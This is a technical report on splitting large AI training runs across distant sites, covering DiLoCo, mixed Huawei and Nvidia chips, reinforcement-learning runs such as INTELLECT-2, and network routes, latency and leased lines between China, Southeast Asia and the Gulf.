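All the efficiency figures are ratios of speed. They include time spent waiting but exclude any efficiency the chips already lose at a single site. The 120 km results are well supported but are weak evidence about a training run between countries, because a signal takes 0.6 milliseconds to travel 120 km and 10 milliseconds to travel 2,000 km.

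### When a run can sync at every step

In data-parallel training, syncing at every step is practical if the exchange takes much less time than the step's computing, or if the chips can compute during the exchange. Epoch AI's hypothetical 10-gigawatt run, described in the first section, meets the first condition. But its model has 72 trillion parameters, so the links between neighbouring sites need as much bandwidth as 7,500 wavelengths of the kind China Telecom used.

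A model of 405 billion parameters needs much less. Between two sites, each step moves 6,480 gigabits each way, and computing takes about 26 seconds. The next table gives the utilization when chips wait for the whole exchange at every step:

| Link | Exchange time | Utilization |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 Gbit/s, as in INTELLECT-1's global ring | 6 hours | 0.1% |
| 70 Gbit/s, as in China Mobile's test | 93 s | 22% |
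| 800 Gbit/s, one wavelength | 8.1 s | 76% |
| 4,800 Gbit/s, six wavelengths | 1.4 s | 95% |

Overlap greatly reduces the bandwidth requirement. In the simulation by Charles and colleagues, ordinary data-parallel training of this model reached 95% utilization at 324 gigabits per second, so a single wavelength would be enough. Distance adds little if the software sends a few large messages instead of thousands of small ones.

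An operator who can lease several hundred gigabits per second could therefore train a model of this size across two distant sites with almost no waiting and no loss of quality. With only ten gigabits per second, the operator would have to sync less often and accept any loss of quality from DiLoCo. Inside China, the telecom companies that ran these trials own the fibre. Whether a developer could get a whole wavelength to a foreign site depends on the routes out of the country, which a later section covers.

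### Chips from different makers

A Chinese site may use Huawei's Ascend chips while the foreign site uses Nvidia's. Google's test used two generations of its own TPUs, which ran at different speeds but shared one family of software. Chips from different makers also differ in their software and arithmetic.

Programs for Nvidia chips rely on Nvidia's own libraries for computing and communication. Other makers have their own, and the communication libraries generally cannot exchange data with one another. *H2* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a common layer built over several makers' software, with more than 300 standardized operations. It also describes a new communication library that lets different makers' chips read and write each other's memory directly, which is faster than copying everything through the servers' ordinary processors.

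**Number formats.** Nvidia's H100 can train with 8-bit floating-point numbers, but Huawei's Ascend 910B does not support them. Chips that share one copy of a model must exchange numbers in a format they all support, which may mean giving up the fastest format.

**Numerical differences.** Even with the same format, two chips can get different answers, because computers round after each addition and chips add in different orders. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000, rounding removes each 4 and the total is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,010. Training involves an enormous number of such sums.

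DeepLink's *多训练芯片通用框架(ditorch)*, the documentation for the laboratory's software, includes a sample comparison between a Huawei 910B and an ordinary processor. Most operations agreed exactly, but one common type of layer differed by up to 0.004, and one calculation of a vector's length differed by 1,474. The sample does not include the length itself, so we can't tell how serious that second difference is. When an operation looks wrong, the software can move it to an ordinary processor, where it runs more slowly.

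Tang and colleagues tested whether such differences accumulate. They trained a 20-billion-parameter model for 300 steps on each of four unnamed types of chip and compared its loss at every step with the loss on an Nvidia A100. The average differences were 0.39, 0.48, 0.58 and 1.2%, all within their limit of 1.5%. These figures should not be converted into compute using the earlier relationship between loss and compute, because they count deviations in both directions. A chip whose loss was sometimes higher and sometimes lower than the A100's would show a difference without training a worse model. However, 300 steps are too few to rule out a small lasting disadvantage.

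One of the four chip types has 96 gigabytes of memory and a peak speed of 182 trillion operations per second, while another has 32 gigabytes and a peak speed of 512 trillion. If a model's layers were split between equal numbers of the two in proportion to speed, the faster chips would take 74% of the layers with 25% of the combined memory. Splitting the layers in proportion to memory instead would leave the faster chips idle most of the time.

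### Mixing chips inside one copy

Tang and colleagues used pipeline parallelism to combine different types of chip, with each stage running on a single type. Their software searched for the division of layers that best balanced speed, memory and communication. They trained a 100-billion-parameter model on 1,024 chips of four types up to 16.37% faster than expected from single-type baselines.

Mixing gives a gain because the baseline includes chips with little memory, which are inefficient when they have to train a large model alone. The software must then split the model into more pieces or recompute results that it cannot store. In a mixed pipeline, chips with more memory can take the stages that need it. The result does not mean that mixed chips beat the same amount of computing power in chips of one good type.

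周 and colleagues trained with mixed chips over the same long fibre. They added four dual-chip BI150 cards, made by the Chinese company Iluvatar, to the 24 H20s. They report an efficiency of 95.47%, measured as tokens per second per card relative to the H20s alone at one site. Counting each Iluvatar chip separately, as one would for most hardware, lowers this to 84%.

Total throughput, a more informative measure, was 18% higher than with only the 24 H20s at two sites, but the team had also shortened the pipeline from six stages to four. By the formula above, that change alone should have raised speed by about 11%, leaving roughly 6% for the added chips. This estimate is rough because the new layout also had more chips working together on each layer. Still, the 95% figure probably overstates how well the mixture performed.

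### Giving each type of chip its own copy

DiLoCo requires little compatibility between different types of chips. Each site trains a full copy of the model with its own software and number formats, and only the outer updates have to be in a common format. Shanghai AI Laboratory and China's National University of Defense Technology used this approach for a much larger run.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Di-PS*, describe the training of a 100-billion-parameter model on 2.3 trillion tokens in 33 days. By the usual formula that is 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times the compute of Covenant-72B. Up to nine clusters took part, with 10,112 chips at the peak. Li and colleagues do not name the cities, the distances or the chip makers. (They call the chips NPUs, a term often used for Huawei's, but they also use it for the Nvidia chips that trained Meta's Llama 3.)

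Each cluster trained alone for about two hours, then uploaded its weights to a group of 16 ordinary servers. The servers waited briefly for other clusters, discarded any update of abnormal size, and averaged the rest, giving more weight to clusters that had processed more text. They then applied Nesterov momentum and sent back the new weights. Unlike Google's syncer, this system exchanged the whole model at once.

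The peak speeds in the next table are calculated from the clusters' totals. Times are in seconds.

| Cluster type | Clusters | Chips in each | Peak per chip, trillion operations per second | Upload | Combining | Download | Failures in 33 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1,024 | 370 | 195 | 110 | 135 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 896 | 370 | 193 | 110 | 134 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1,472 | 224 | 60 | 110 | 67 | 4 |
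| D | 1 | 448 | 512 | 86 | 110 | 80 | 2 |
| E | 1 | 2,176 | 220 | 116 | 110 | 121 | 31 |

A sync took a type A cluster 440 seconds, or 6% of two hours. Li and colleagues call this 6% overhead compared with single-cluster training, but they did not train a single-cluster version. The 6% is the share of time the clusters spent syncing, so it measures only the waiting penalty. The servers' slow processors accounted for between a quarter and a half of the sync time, and would have taken the same 110 seconds at any distance.

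The stated bandwidth of 10 to 25 gigabits per second probably applies to each server rather than to a whole cluster. At 16 bits per weight, the model is 1,600 gigabits, and cluster C uploaded it in 60 seconds, or about 27 gigabits per second. The type A clusters uploaded at about 8 gigabits per second. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how many machines in each cluster could send at once.

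The 41 breakdowns in the clusters took up only about 49 hours in total, or 0.7% of the nine clusters' possible working time. Each lasted 71 minutes on average and stopped only the cluster where it happened. But 31 of them were in cluster E, which was new. If those took the average time to repair, cluster E lost about 5% of the month, which is a more realistic allowance for a newly built site.

The 6% also leaves out time when clusters were unavailable. Over the 33 days, the run achieved about 15% of the nine clusters' combined peak speed. Some of the shortfall came from clusters joining late or leaving early, and some from chips never reaching their peak even at a single site. The published figures do not separate these two causes.

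Differences in speed between clusters could have been a bigger problem than waiting. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter model on four simulated clusters, letting each cluster sync whenever it was ready ruined training, even when speeds differed by only 10%. With the filtering and weighting described above, training stayed stable with differences of up to 200%. But in early small tests where speeds differed more than 100-fold, the system discarded most of what the slowest clusters produced.

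Li and colleagues also report training 1.27 to 4.67 times as fast as synchronous DiLoCo. In some of those tests the fastest cluster was eight times as fast as the slowest and had to wait for it at every sync. A developer with two sites could avoid most of this waiting by giving the slower one smaller batches.

As with INTELLECT-1, nobody knows how much quality the large run lost. The model scored 81.4% on MMLU, between Llama 3.1 70B (79.3%) and Qwen2.5-72B (85.0%), but the three learned from different data. The closest thing to a controlled test used a 14-billion-parameter model and 16 simulated clusters:

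| Method | BBH (reasoning) | MMLU (knowledge) | DROP (reading) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel | 69.4 | 77.1 | 70.3 |
| DiLoCo | 68.4 | 73.4 | 64.6 |
| Di-PS | 72.6 | 76.1 | 68.2 |

Di-PS did better than DiLoCo on all three exams but worse than data-parallel training on two. With two copies instead of 16, the gap would probably be smaller.

### Ascend in China and Nvidia abroad

Neither Tang and colleagues nor Li and colleagues name their chips, so their results are not direct measurements of Ascend combined with Nvidia. The Ascend part of such a run is feasible. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes models of 105 billion to more than a trillion parameters trained entirely on Ascend chips, after extensive checks that the arithmetic matched that of other hardware.

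Separate copies look like the safer choice for a split run. Small rounding differences between them should matter little, because training on different text makes the copies drift much further apart. A faulty operation is more dangerous, because it could push one copy's updates in the wrong direction round after round, and a filter based only on update size might miss it. The developer would have to check each site's arithmetic before the run, as Liu and colleagues did.

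With separate copies, each site also needs enough memory and chips to train the whole model. A pipeline can use a site too small for that, but then the two makers' chips have to exchange data at every step.

If both sites are large enough, a hardware penalty of a few percent is plausible, mostly from breakdowns at the newer site. This assumes the developer counts the Ascend chips at the speed they actually reach in training. Their lower speed would reduce the run's raw compute even at a single site.

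## INTELLECT-2: generating answers in one place and training in another

The runs described so far were all pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers usually follow it with reinforcement learning, in which the model practises solving problems. This stage is easier to divide between sites because most of the work is writing answers, and the machines that write them hardly need to communicate. When Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 in 2025, volunteers' machines around the world wrote the answers while a single cluster did the training.

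### One round of reinforcement learning

1. The software gives the model a batch of problems, such as mathematics questions or programming tasks.
2. The model writes several answers to each problem.
3. A program scores every answer, for example by checking the final number or running tests on the code.
4. The software compares each score with the average for the same problem.
5. The optimizer adjusts the weights so that better-than-average answers become more likely and worse ones less likely.
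6. The machines that write answers receive the new weights, and the next round begins.

In GRPO, the method behind most of the runs below, the comparison in the fourth step is essentially

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

where r_i is the score of answer i, G the number of answers to the problem, and A_i the strength and direction of the adjustment. If 4 of 16 answers are right and a right answer scores 1, each right answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, every A_i is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

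Each generating machine, or small group of machines, holds the whole model, works on its own problems and sends back only text. At 4 bytes per token, 4,096 answers of 10,000 tokens come to about 160 megabytes, while the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model take up more than 60 gigabytes. The training chips still exchange gradients constantly, so they stay at one site. They train only one copy of the model, so there is no quality penalty from averaging copies.

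The new weights are therefore the only large transfer. In synchronous reinforcement learning, the machines that generate answers wait for the new weights to arrive. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, they keep generating answers with older weights until the new ones arrive, while the training site uses answers it already has. This removes the waiting, but the model learns from answers generated by a slightly older version of itself, which could make it worse.

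### The INTELLECT-2 run

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes two weeks of further training for QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model that had already been through reinforcement learning. The problems came from a set of 259,000 mathematics questions and 26,000 programming tasks. In each step, the volunteers' machines generated 16 answers to each of 256 problems, and the training cluster used these answers for eight optimizer updates. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 nodes took part.

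After each step, the training cluster cut the 62 gigabytes of new weights into pieces and passed them to relay servers. Volunteers could download the first pieces before the relays had received the last. Reaching all nodes took 14 minutes on average, or about 590 megabits per second. The team did two main runs, which differed in how long the answers were supposed to be:

| | Shorter answers | Longer answers |
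|---|---|---|
| Target length, tokens | 1,000–4,000 | 2,000–10,000 |
| Sending the weights | 14 min | 14 min |
| Writing and checking enough answers | 22 min | 29 min |
| Total delay | 36 min | 43 min |
| Training on one batch | 22 min | 21 min |

The total delay is about two training steps or less in both runs, so Jaghouar and colleagues let the generators use weights two steps old. They report almost no idle time on the training chips but give no utilization figure. In the run with longer answers, the generators took 29 minutes to fill a batch that the training cluster processed in 21. Some generators must have started on the next batch before the previous one was complete, or the cluster would have waited 8 minutes in every 29.

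Generation used 4.5 times as much compute as training, partly because the team discarded every problem on which all 16 answers got the same score and kept generating until it had a full batch of problems with differing scores. Elsewhere the paper gives a ratio of about 4 to 1, as does Epoch AI.

The finished model was only slightly better than the one it started from:

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
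|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a gain of 2.2 points amounts to less than one more correct answer. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gain to the starting model, QwQ-32B, which they say had little room to improve through more training of the same kind. They did not repeat the run at a single site, so the run is weaker evidence about quality than about speed, and the scores can't show whether the old weights did any harm.

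### How old the weights can be

Before the main runs, the team tested how old weights affected a model with 1.5 billion parameters. With weights up to four steps old, its training scores rose along the same curve as in a synchronous run.

Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *AuroraRL*, got a less comfortable result with a 4-billion-parameter model, which they tested on two exams after 800 steps:

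| Greatest age of the weights | MATH-500 | AIME 2024, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 90.4 | 72.8 |
| 2 steps | 88.8 | 67.4 |
| 4 steps | 89.0 | 63.0 |

The fall on AIME amounts to only about three problems, and on MATH-500 four steps did no worse than two. Ruan and colleagues also had a stake in the outcome, because their own system never lets weights get more than one step old. Still, tests after training may reveal damage that scores during training do not. The two teams also counted differently, since Ruan and colleagues counted single optimizer updates, while each step in the main INTELLECT-2 runs contained eight, which put INTELLECT-2's weights about 16 updates behind.

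Developers of larger models have set very different limits on the age of answers. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a run that discarded any answer more than one optimizer step old. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-3*, allowed up to eight steps for Prime Intellect's next model, which has 106 billion parameters. Their generators switched to new weights in the middle of an answer, so often only the beginning of a long answer came from old weights. Training with one algorithm, GSPO, collapsed in an early test at a lag of eight steps, so the tolerable age depends partly on the algorithm. Some kinds of training need fresher answers still, such as distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher (*Train High, Ship Low*, 2026).

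A lag of one or two steps therefore seems fairly safe, while four or more is risky, though it has worked for some teams. Both comparisons of different lags used small models.

### Sending 671 billion weights

At 8 bits each, DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights come to 5,368 gigabits. How hard it is to send that much data depends on how often the generators need a new set of weights. Each step took 21 to 22 minutes in INTELLECT-2 and about 25 minutes in INTELLECT-3, but only about a minute for an 8-billion-parameter model in tests by Ruan and colleagues. A very large model that writes long answers would probably take closer to 25 minutes per step.

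| Link | Time for all weights | In 25-minute steps | In 1-minute steps | Time for a 2% update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 89 min | 3.6 | 89 | 107 s |
| 10 Gbit/s | 8.9 min | 0.36 | 8.9 | 11 s |
| 100 Gbit/s | 54 s | 0.04 | 0.9 | 1 s |

With 25-minute steps, any link faster than 3.6 gigabits per second can deliver each version of the model before the next one is ready. At 1 gigabit per second, the operator could send only every fourth version. Each one sent would be 3.6 steps old when it arrived and more than seven steps old when the next one arrived.

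The last column is much lower because each step of reinforcement learning changes very few weights in the 16-bit copy that generators normally use. The 16-bit format rounds away any change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight, which is about 0.00004 for a weight of 0.01. A typical training step moves that weight by about 0.000003, so it takes around 13 steps in the same direction to change the generators' copy. The training site keeps a more precise 32-bit copy, in which the small changes add up. Pretraining steps are roughly 100 times larger, so pretraining does not get the same reduction.

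*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of the 16-bit weights stayed the same from one step to the next in five models of up to 7 billion parameters. Ruan and colleagues found that 1.85% of the weights changed in a 72-billion-parameter model. The training site can therefore send just the new values and their positions, and the generators will hold exactly the same weights as if they had received the full set.

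The 2% in the table comes from Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think*, which reports an average update of 20.3 gibibytes for a 1,024-gibibyte model. Fireworks sells generating capacity, so it has an interest in the claim, but its figures agree with the academic ones. It also sends a full copy of the model from time to time, which reduces the overall saving from 98% to 94%. Rounding is coarser at 8 bits per weight, so even fewer weights should change, which makes 2% a cautious assumption for DeepSeek-V3.

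Miahi and Belilovsky also tried the method over the public internet, with a 7-billion-parameter model and a connection of about 400 megabits per second. The average update was 108 megabytes instead of 14 gigabytes, which cuts the transfer time from nearly five minutes to about two seconds.

Ruan and colleagues measured the effect on speed with training chips in the US and generators in Canada, joined by a link of 0.5 to 1 gigabit per second. For models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, sending only the changes to the weights kept the run within 1.3 to 8.9% of single-site speed, while sending all the weights lost 59 to 90%. They calculated the single-site speed by substituting faster transfers into the record of the split run. In another test, spreading four generators over Canada, Japan, the Netherlands and Iceland made the run 13.7% slower than keeping all four in Canada.

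### INTELLECT-3 and Composer 2

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3 without volunteers, on a single cluster of 512 H200 chips (Senghaas et al.). The software still kept the two jobs on separate chips, with 16 nodes for training and 44 for generation.

The largest published run across regions is now Composer 2, a programming model from Cursor. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with 1.04 trillion parameters, and used AI chips in three regions. Generators ran in the US and Europe. After every step, the training cluster uploaded the changed weights to ordinary cloud storage, and each generating cluster downloaded them and rebuilt the model, so the clusters needed no direct connection. Cursor says an update was "a handful of gigabytes", which is less than Fireworks AI's average, even though Fireworks supplied the generators for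 this run.

Fireworks AI says a new version reached all clusters within a few minutes. That would be slow inside a datacenter, where updating a complete trillion-parameter model on thousands of chips can take about 20 seconds, according to *SparseRL-Sync* (2026). But it is short compared with steps of 20 minutes or more.

Composer 2 scored 61.3% on Cursor's own programming test, compared with 36.0% for Kimi K2.5. Part of the gain came from extra pretraining on code, and Cursor did not publish a single-site comparison. The run still shows that the method works for a frontier-size model and can produce a large improvement, neither of which INTELLECT-2 had shown.

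### If one country generates and the other trains

Training took 18% of the compute in INTELLECT-2 and 27% of the nodes in INTELLECT-3. A developer with about a quarter of its chips in one country and the rest in another could therefore train at the smaller site and generate answers at the larger one. Counting only the chips at the training site would miss most of the run's compute. If the two sites were the same size, training would take a third to a half of the chips at one site, and the rest of that site's chips could also generate answers.

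The generating site can use a worse network and more varied chips. *StreamRL* (2025) reports a test that trained a model on H800s, another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, and generated answers on 32 H20s in a second datacenter. Throughput per unit of hardware cost was 1.23 to 1.31 times as high as when the H800 cluster did both jobs, because H20s are good value for generation. Over a dedicated link of 80 gigabits per second, sending even a 72-billion-parameter model took less than 2% of the time in each round.

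Using different makers' chips would be riskier. Even with identical weights, the generating and training software can assign noticeably different probabilities to the same word. Senghaas and colleagues found that this could crash a run after several days, and they excluded the words whose probabilities differed most. Such differences might be more frequent with Huawei chips at one site and Nvidia chips at the other, a combination that none of these runs tried.

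Dividing the training half as well looks less attractive. Miahi and Belilovsky did this with four trainers, using a variant of DiLoCo. Training stayed stable with at most eight steps between syncs, or four for one of the models, whereas pretraining runs have used intervals of 30 to 500 steps.

A developer who keeps all the training at one site should lose only a few percent of training speed to distance, plus any quality lost by generating answers with older weights. But each generating site needs a complete and current copy of the model, so the weights would be in both countries throughout the run. If all the generators were abroad, a long break in the connection would stop the training once the stored answers ran out. The developer would also need a pretrained model to start from, which Prime Intellect and Cursor both took from someone else.

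## Network routes from China to Southeast Asia and the Gulf

Any training run split between China and another country depends on an international link. The nearest foreign sites to southern China are in Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore, 1,700 to 2,600 km from Hong Kong. The UAE is about 6,000 km away, and Jeddah, in western Saudi Arabia, is nearly 7,700 km away.

None of these distances rules out a training run that syncs occasionally. But ordinary internet connections into China are far too slow, so the developer would need to lease capacity. On the Gulf routes, a broken cable can take months to repair.

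### Cables and land routes

Several submarine cables run from southern China through the South China Sea. The Asia Direct Cable, which opened in late 2024, connects Hong Kong and Shantou, in Guangdong province, with Vietnam, Thailand and Singapore. The older Asia Pacific Gateway links landing points near Shanghai and in Hong Kong to those three countries and Malaysia. Johor, a Malaysian state with many new datacenters, is across a narrow strait from Singapore. The network operator Zenlayer measures a 1-millisecond round trip between them, so a site in Johor can use Singapore's cables with almost no extra delay. Chinese carriers also have fibre across the land borders with Vietnam, Laos and Myanmar, where it connects to networks that continue to Thailand.

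The most direct cable to the Gulf states is Asia-Africa-Europe-1 (AAE-1). It runs from Hong Kong through Southeast Asia and past India to Fujairah in the UAE, then up the Red Sea to Jeddah and on to Europe. Traffic can also switch in Singapore to SEA-ME-WE 4 (SMW4), which runs from there to Fujairah, Jeddah and France.

The UAE is easier to reach safely than Saudi Arabia. *Navigating Hostile Waters* (Mauldin, 2026) explains that most of the UAE's cables land in Fujairah, which faces the open sea outside the Strait of Hormuz. Saudi Arabia gets the vast majority of its international bandwidth from cables that land on its Red Sea coast. Cables from Asia can reach that coast only through the Bab el-Mandeb Strait, between Yemen and East Africa. Fifteen cables pass through the strait, according to AP News (*Commercial shipping likely cut Red Sea cables that disrupted internet access*, 2025).

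Land networks connect the UAE to its neighbours, so traffic for Riyadh could come ashore in Fujairah and continue overland. But Mauldin warns that the region's land networks may lack the capacity to replace its submarine cables.

### Round-trip times

Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel 1 km of fibre, so every 1,000 km adds at least 10 milliseconds to a round trip. The next table compares this minimum with round trips that Zenlayer and Microsoft measured on their own networks in 2025. The distances are the shortest paths over the Earth's surface.

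| From Hong Kong to | Distance | Minimum | Zenlayer, private network | Zenlayer, public network | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangkok | 1,730 km | 17 ms | 53 ms | 58 ms | – |
| Johor Bahru | 2,570 km | 26 ms | 30 ms | – | – |
| Singapore | 2,580 km | 26 ms | 29 ms | 35 ms | 36 ms |
| Dubai | 5,950 km | 60 ms | 104 ms | 109 ms | 113 ms |
| Riyadh | 6,820 km | 68 ms | 145 ms | 261 ms | – |
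| Jeddah | 7,650 km | 76 ms | – | 243 ms | – |

The private route to Singapore is close to the physical limit. Bangkok is nearer to Hong Kong but takes almost twice as long to reach, apparently because the traffic goes through Singapore. The private network takes 29 milliseconds from Hong Kong to Singapore and 24 from Singapore to Bangkok, or 53 in total. Traffic from Hanoi to Bangkok takes 70 milliseconds, exactly the total for a route through Hong Kong and Singapore, although the two cities are only about 1,000 km apart. An operator with fibre across Laos could make this delay much shorter.

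Traffic to Dubai also seems to go through Singapore. Routing also explains the long public paths to Saudi Arabia. On the same public network, Hong Kong to Dubai takes 109 milliseconds and Dubai to Jeddah takes 43, so Hong Kong to Jeddah through Dubai would take about 152 milliseconds. The measured time is 243 milliseconds, which suggests a large detour, possibly through Europe.

All these figures are for routes that start in Hong Kong. Starting from Shenzhen or Guangzhou would add only a millisecond or two, but Shanghai would add at least 12 and Beijing at least 20. A private line from southern China to Johor or Singapore would therefore have a round trip of a little over 30 milliseconds. That is not much longer than the 20 milliseconds or so between Qingyang and Hangzhou. Purple Mountain Laboratories trained a model between those two cities, over 2,000 km of fibre, with little loss of speed.

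### The public internet into China

Ordinary traffic takes similar cables but performs much worse when it enters mainland China. *Characterizing Transnational Internet Performance and the Great Bottleneck of China* (Zhu, Man and colleagues, 2020) compared connections between 29 countries and regions in 2019. The researchers rented servers in most of them and repeatedly downloaded a large file from each to the others, capping the speed at 4 megabits per second. Twenty-three countries and regions had fast, stable connections. Mainland China had the slowest incoming data on average, behind five African countries with unstable networks, but data leaving China moved as quickly as in the best-connected countries.

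The team then tested 450 pairs of machines in China and abroad over a total of 53 days. The slowdown affected 79% of the pairs. More than 70% spent over five hours a day below 1 megabit per second, usually at busy times. A typical affected route lost 5 to 15% of incoming packets over a whole day and 10 to 50% at the worst times, but almost no outgoing packets.

Renting servers with faster network connections made no difference, and downloads between Chinese cities had no lasting slowdowns. Zhu and colleagues traced most of the losses to routers run by Chinese internet providers, often deep inside the country. They could not tell whether the cause was too little investment or a deliberate limit on capacity. They thought active interference by China's censorship system was unlikely, because the losses looked like congestion and did not depend on the content or the protocol.

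Hong Kong was the exception. Connections from there into the mainland were slow for only about three hours a day on average, and Hong Kong's links to other countries had no noticeable slowdown.

Speeds may have changed since 2019, but delays were still long in spring 2025, when WonderNetwork's *Global Ping Statistics Yangon and Shenzhen* recorded round trips of roughly 200 to 450 milliseconds between Yangon, Myanmar's largest city, and Shenzhen. Zenlayer measured 50 to 72 milliseconds between Yangon and Hong Kong, which borders Shenzhen. The monitoring company ThousandEyes advises customers to expect much more packet loss and delay when traffic crosses China's border networks.

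For training, the direction of the loss matters. DiLoCo has to send outer updates both ways, so it can't avoid the poor direction. A reinforcement-learning run that trains in China and generates answers abroad sends its large weight updates outward, the direction in which the network works well, and brings back only text. But even the text is slow to arrive at these speeds. At 1 megabit per second, the 160 megabytes of answers in the earlier example would take 21 minutes, and a full outer update for a 405-billion-parameter model, at 16 bits per weight, would take 75 days.

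### How distance and lost packets limit a connection

A few lost packets can slow a long-distance connection even when the link has spare capacity. Most internet software sends data with the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP). The receiver acknowledges packets as they arrive, and the sender limits how many unacknowledged packets it has in transit, a limit called the window. In the classic version of TCP, the sender enlarges the window by one packet per round trip while no packets are lost, and halves it when one is.

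A connection sends about one window per round trip, so doubling the round-trip time halves its speed for a given window. Losses keep the window small. After each halving, a window twice as large needs twice as many round trips to recover and sends twice as many packets in each. It can survive only if there are about four times as many packets between losses, so the average window is proportional to one over the square root of the loss rate. This gives a standard approximation from 1997, known as the Mathis equation:

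$$\text{throughput} \approx \frac{\text{packet size}}{\text{round-trip time} \times \sqrt{\text{loss rate}}}$$

The right-hand side also has a constant, which depends on how the receiver acknowledges packets and is close to 1. Suppose each packet carries 1,460 bytes, or 11,680 bits, and one in 10,000 is lost, so the square root of the loss rate is 0.01. At a round trip of 40 milliseconds, one connection carries 11,680 / (0.04 × 0.01), or about 29 megabits per second. At 150 milliseconds, it carries 7.8 megabits per second. Link capacity does not appear in the formula, so a single connection would be no faster on a 100-gigabit link.

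| Packets lost | One connection at 40 ms | One connection at 150 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | 9,200 Mbit/s | 2,500 Mbit/s |
| 1 in 1 million | 290 Mbit/s | 78 Mbit/s |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29 Mbit/s | 7.8 Mbit/s |
| 1 in 200 | 4.1 Mbit/s | 1.1 Mbit/s |
| 1 in 10 | 0.9 Mbit/s | 0.2 Mbit/s |

The bottom row fits the speeds below 1 megabit per second that Zhu and colleagues measured on routes with losses of around 10%. The formula overestimates speed at such high losses because it ignores the time the sender spends waiting when acknowledgements fail to arrive. China Telecom Americas (2019) says its Global Internet service should lose at most one packet in 200. That is far fewer than ordinary traffic into China loses, but still too many for a single fast connection.

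When the software keeps the link full, latency adds almost nothing to a sync that lasts minutes. It matters more if the sites exchange gradients after every step, because ten round trips to Dubai would add about a second to the 8-second exchange over an 800-gigabit link.

The sender can keep the link full despite some loss by opening many connections at once, so that a lost packet halves the window of only one of them. At a loss of one packet in 10,000, filling a 10-gigabit link would take about 340 connections at 40 milliseconds and 1,300 at 150. This works when the losses are random. If packets are lost because the link is already full, extra connections take bandwidth from other users and cause more losses. Newer versions of TCP are also less sensitive to loss. Google's BBR, for example, estimates how much the link can carry instead of slowing down after every loss.

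A reserved link removes most of the problem because no outside traffic competes for it. If the link loses only one packet in a billion, a single classic connection can nearly fill 10 gigabits per second at 40 milliseconds of latency, and four or five connections can do the same at 150 milliseconds.

### Leasing a private line

China controls who can sell such a link. International lines are a basic telecommunications service, which requires a state licence, and traffic must leave the country through gateways approved by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. In practice, customers lease the Chinese end from China Telecom, China Unicom or China Mobile, either directly or through a reseller or foreign partner. According to Zhu and colleagues, these three state-owned carriers supplied 98.5% of mainland China's international bandwidth, with China Telecom alone supplying 58.5%. Foreign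 carriers connected with them outside the mainland.

A 2017 notice from the ministry also restricts how customers use private lines. Carriers must keep a record of each customer and state that the line is only for internal office use. Customers may not use the line to connect datacenters in China and abroad in order to sell telecommunications services. A company that trains its own model over a private line is not selling such services, but the notice does not specify whether training counts as office use. A developer would therefore need the carrier's agreement, and the state would know about the line.

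Network providers sell large capacities as standard products. Zenlayer's *Private Connect* offers ports of 1, 10, 40 and 100 gigabits per second on a private network that includes 11 cities in China. A port's speed is only an upper limit, and the contract determines how much capacity the customer can rely on. Cable operators also lease whole wavelengths, commonly at 100 gigabits per second and at 400 on newer systems.

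According to the Google simulations, with a sync every 100 steps, a 10-gigabit line can support training a 405-billion-parameter model at 80% utilization, and a 100-gigabit line can support 95%. Data-parallel training would need most of a 400-gigabit wavelength to reach 95%.

Carriers usually negotiate the price of large lines privately. One public price is from Alibaba Cloud, which charges $0.55 per gigabyte to copy database backups from mainland China to Singapore, Kuala Lumpur, Bangkok or Dubai. That is about seven times the $0.075 it charges between regions within the mainland. The price to Dubai is the same as to Singapore, although Dubai is more than twice as far away.

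At that rate, sending one 16-bit update of the 405-billion-parameter model out of China would cost about $450. A run that syncs every 100 steps over a 10-gigabit link would send about 27 updates a day, at a cost of about $360,000 a month. With 4-bit updates, the same number of syncs would cost about $90,000 a month. These estimates are high because a large customer with a leased line pays for capacity rather than for each gigabyte, and would almost certainly pay much less.

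### Broken cables

Ships' anchors and fishing gear cause most of the roughly 200 submarine cable faults that occur worldwide each year, according to Mauldin. The time needed to repair one depends heavily on where it happens, because the repair ship needs a permit and has to stay still while it works. In the Red Sea this has led to some very long outages:

| Date of fault | Cables | Time to repair |
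|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | AAE-1, EIG, Seacom | About six months |
| December 2024 | AAE-1 | Until 7 April 2025 |
| 4 March 2025 | PEACE | About three weeks |
| 6–7 September 2025 | SMW4, IMEWE, FALCON and one other | About five months for three; the fourth was still out in March 2026 |

In February 2024, Houthi rebels in Yemen hit the cargo ship *Rubymar* with missiles. The abandoned ship drifted for two weeks and probably damaged the three cables with its anchor. Data Center Dynamics reported that ministries in Houthi-controlled Sana'a later announced that the repairs were complete, which shows how much the work depended on local politics.

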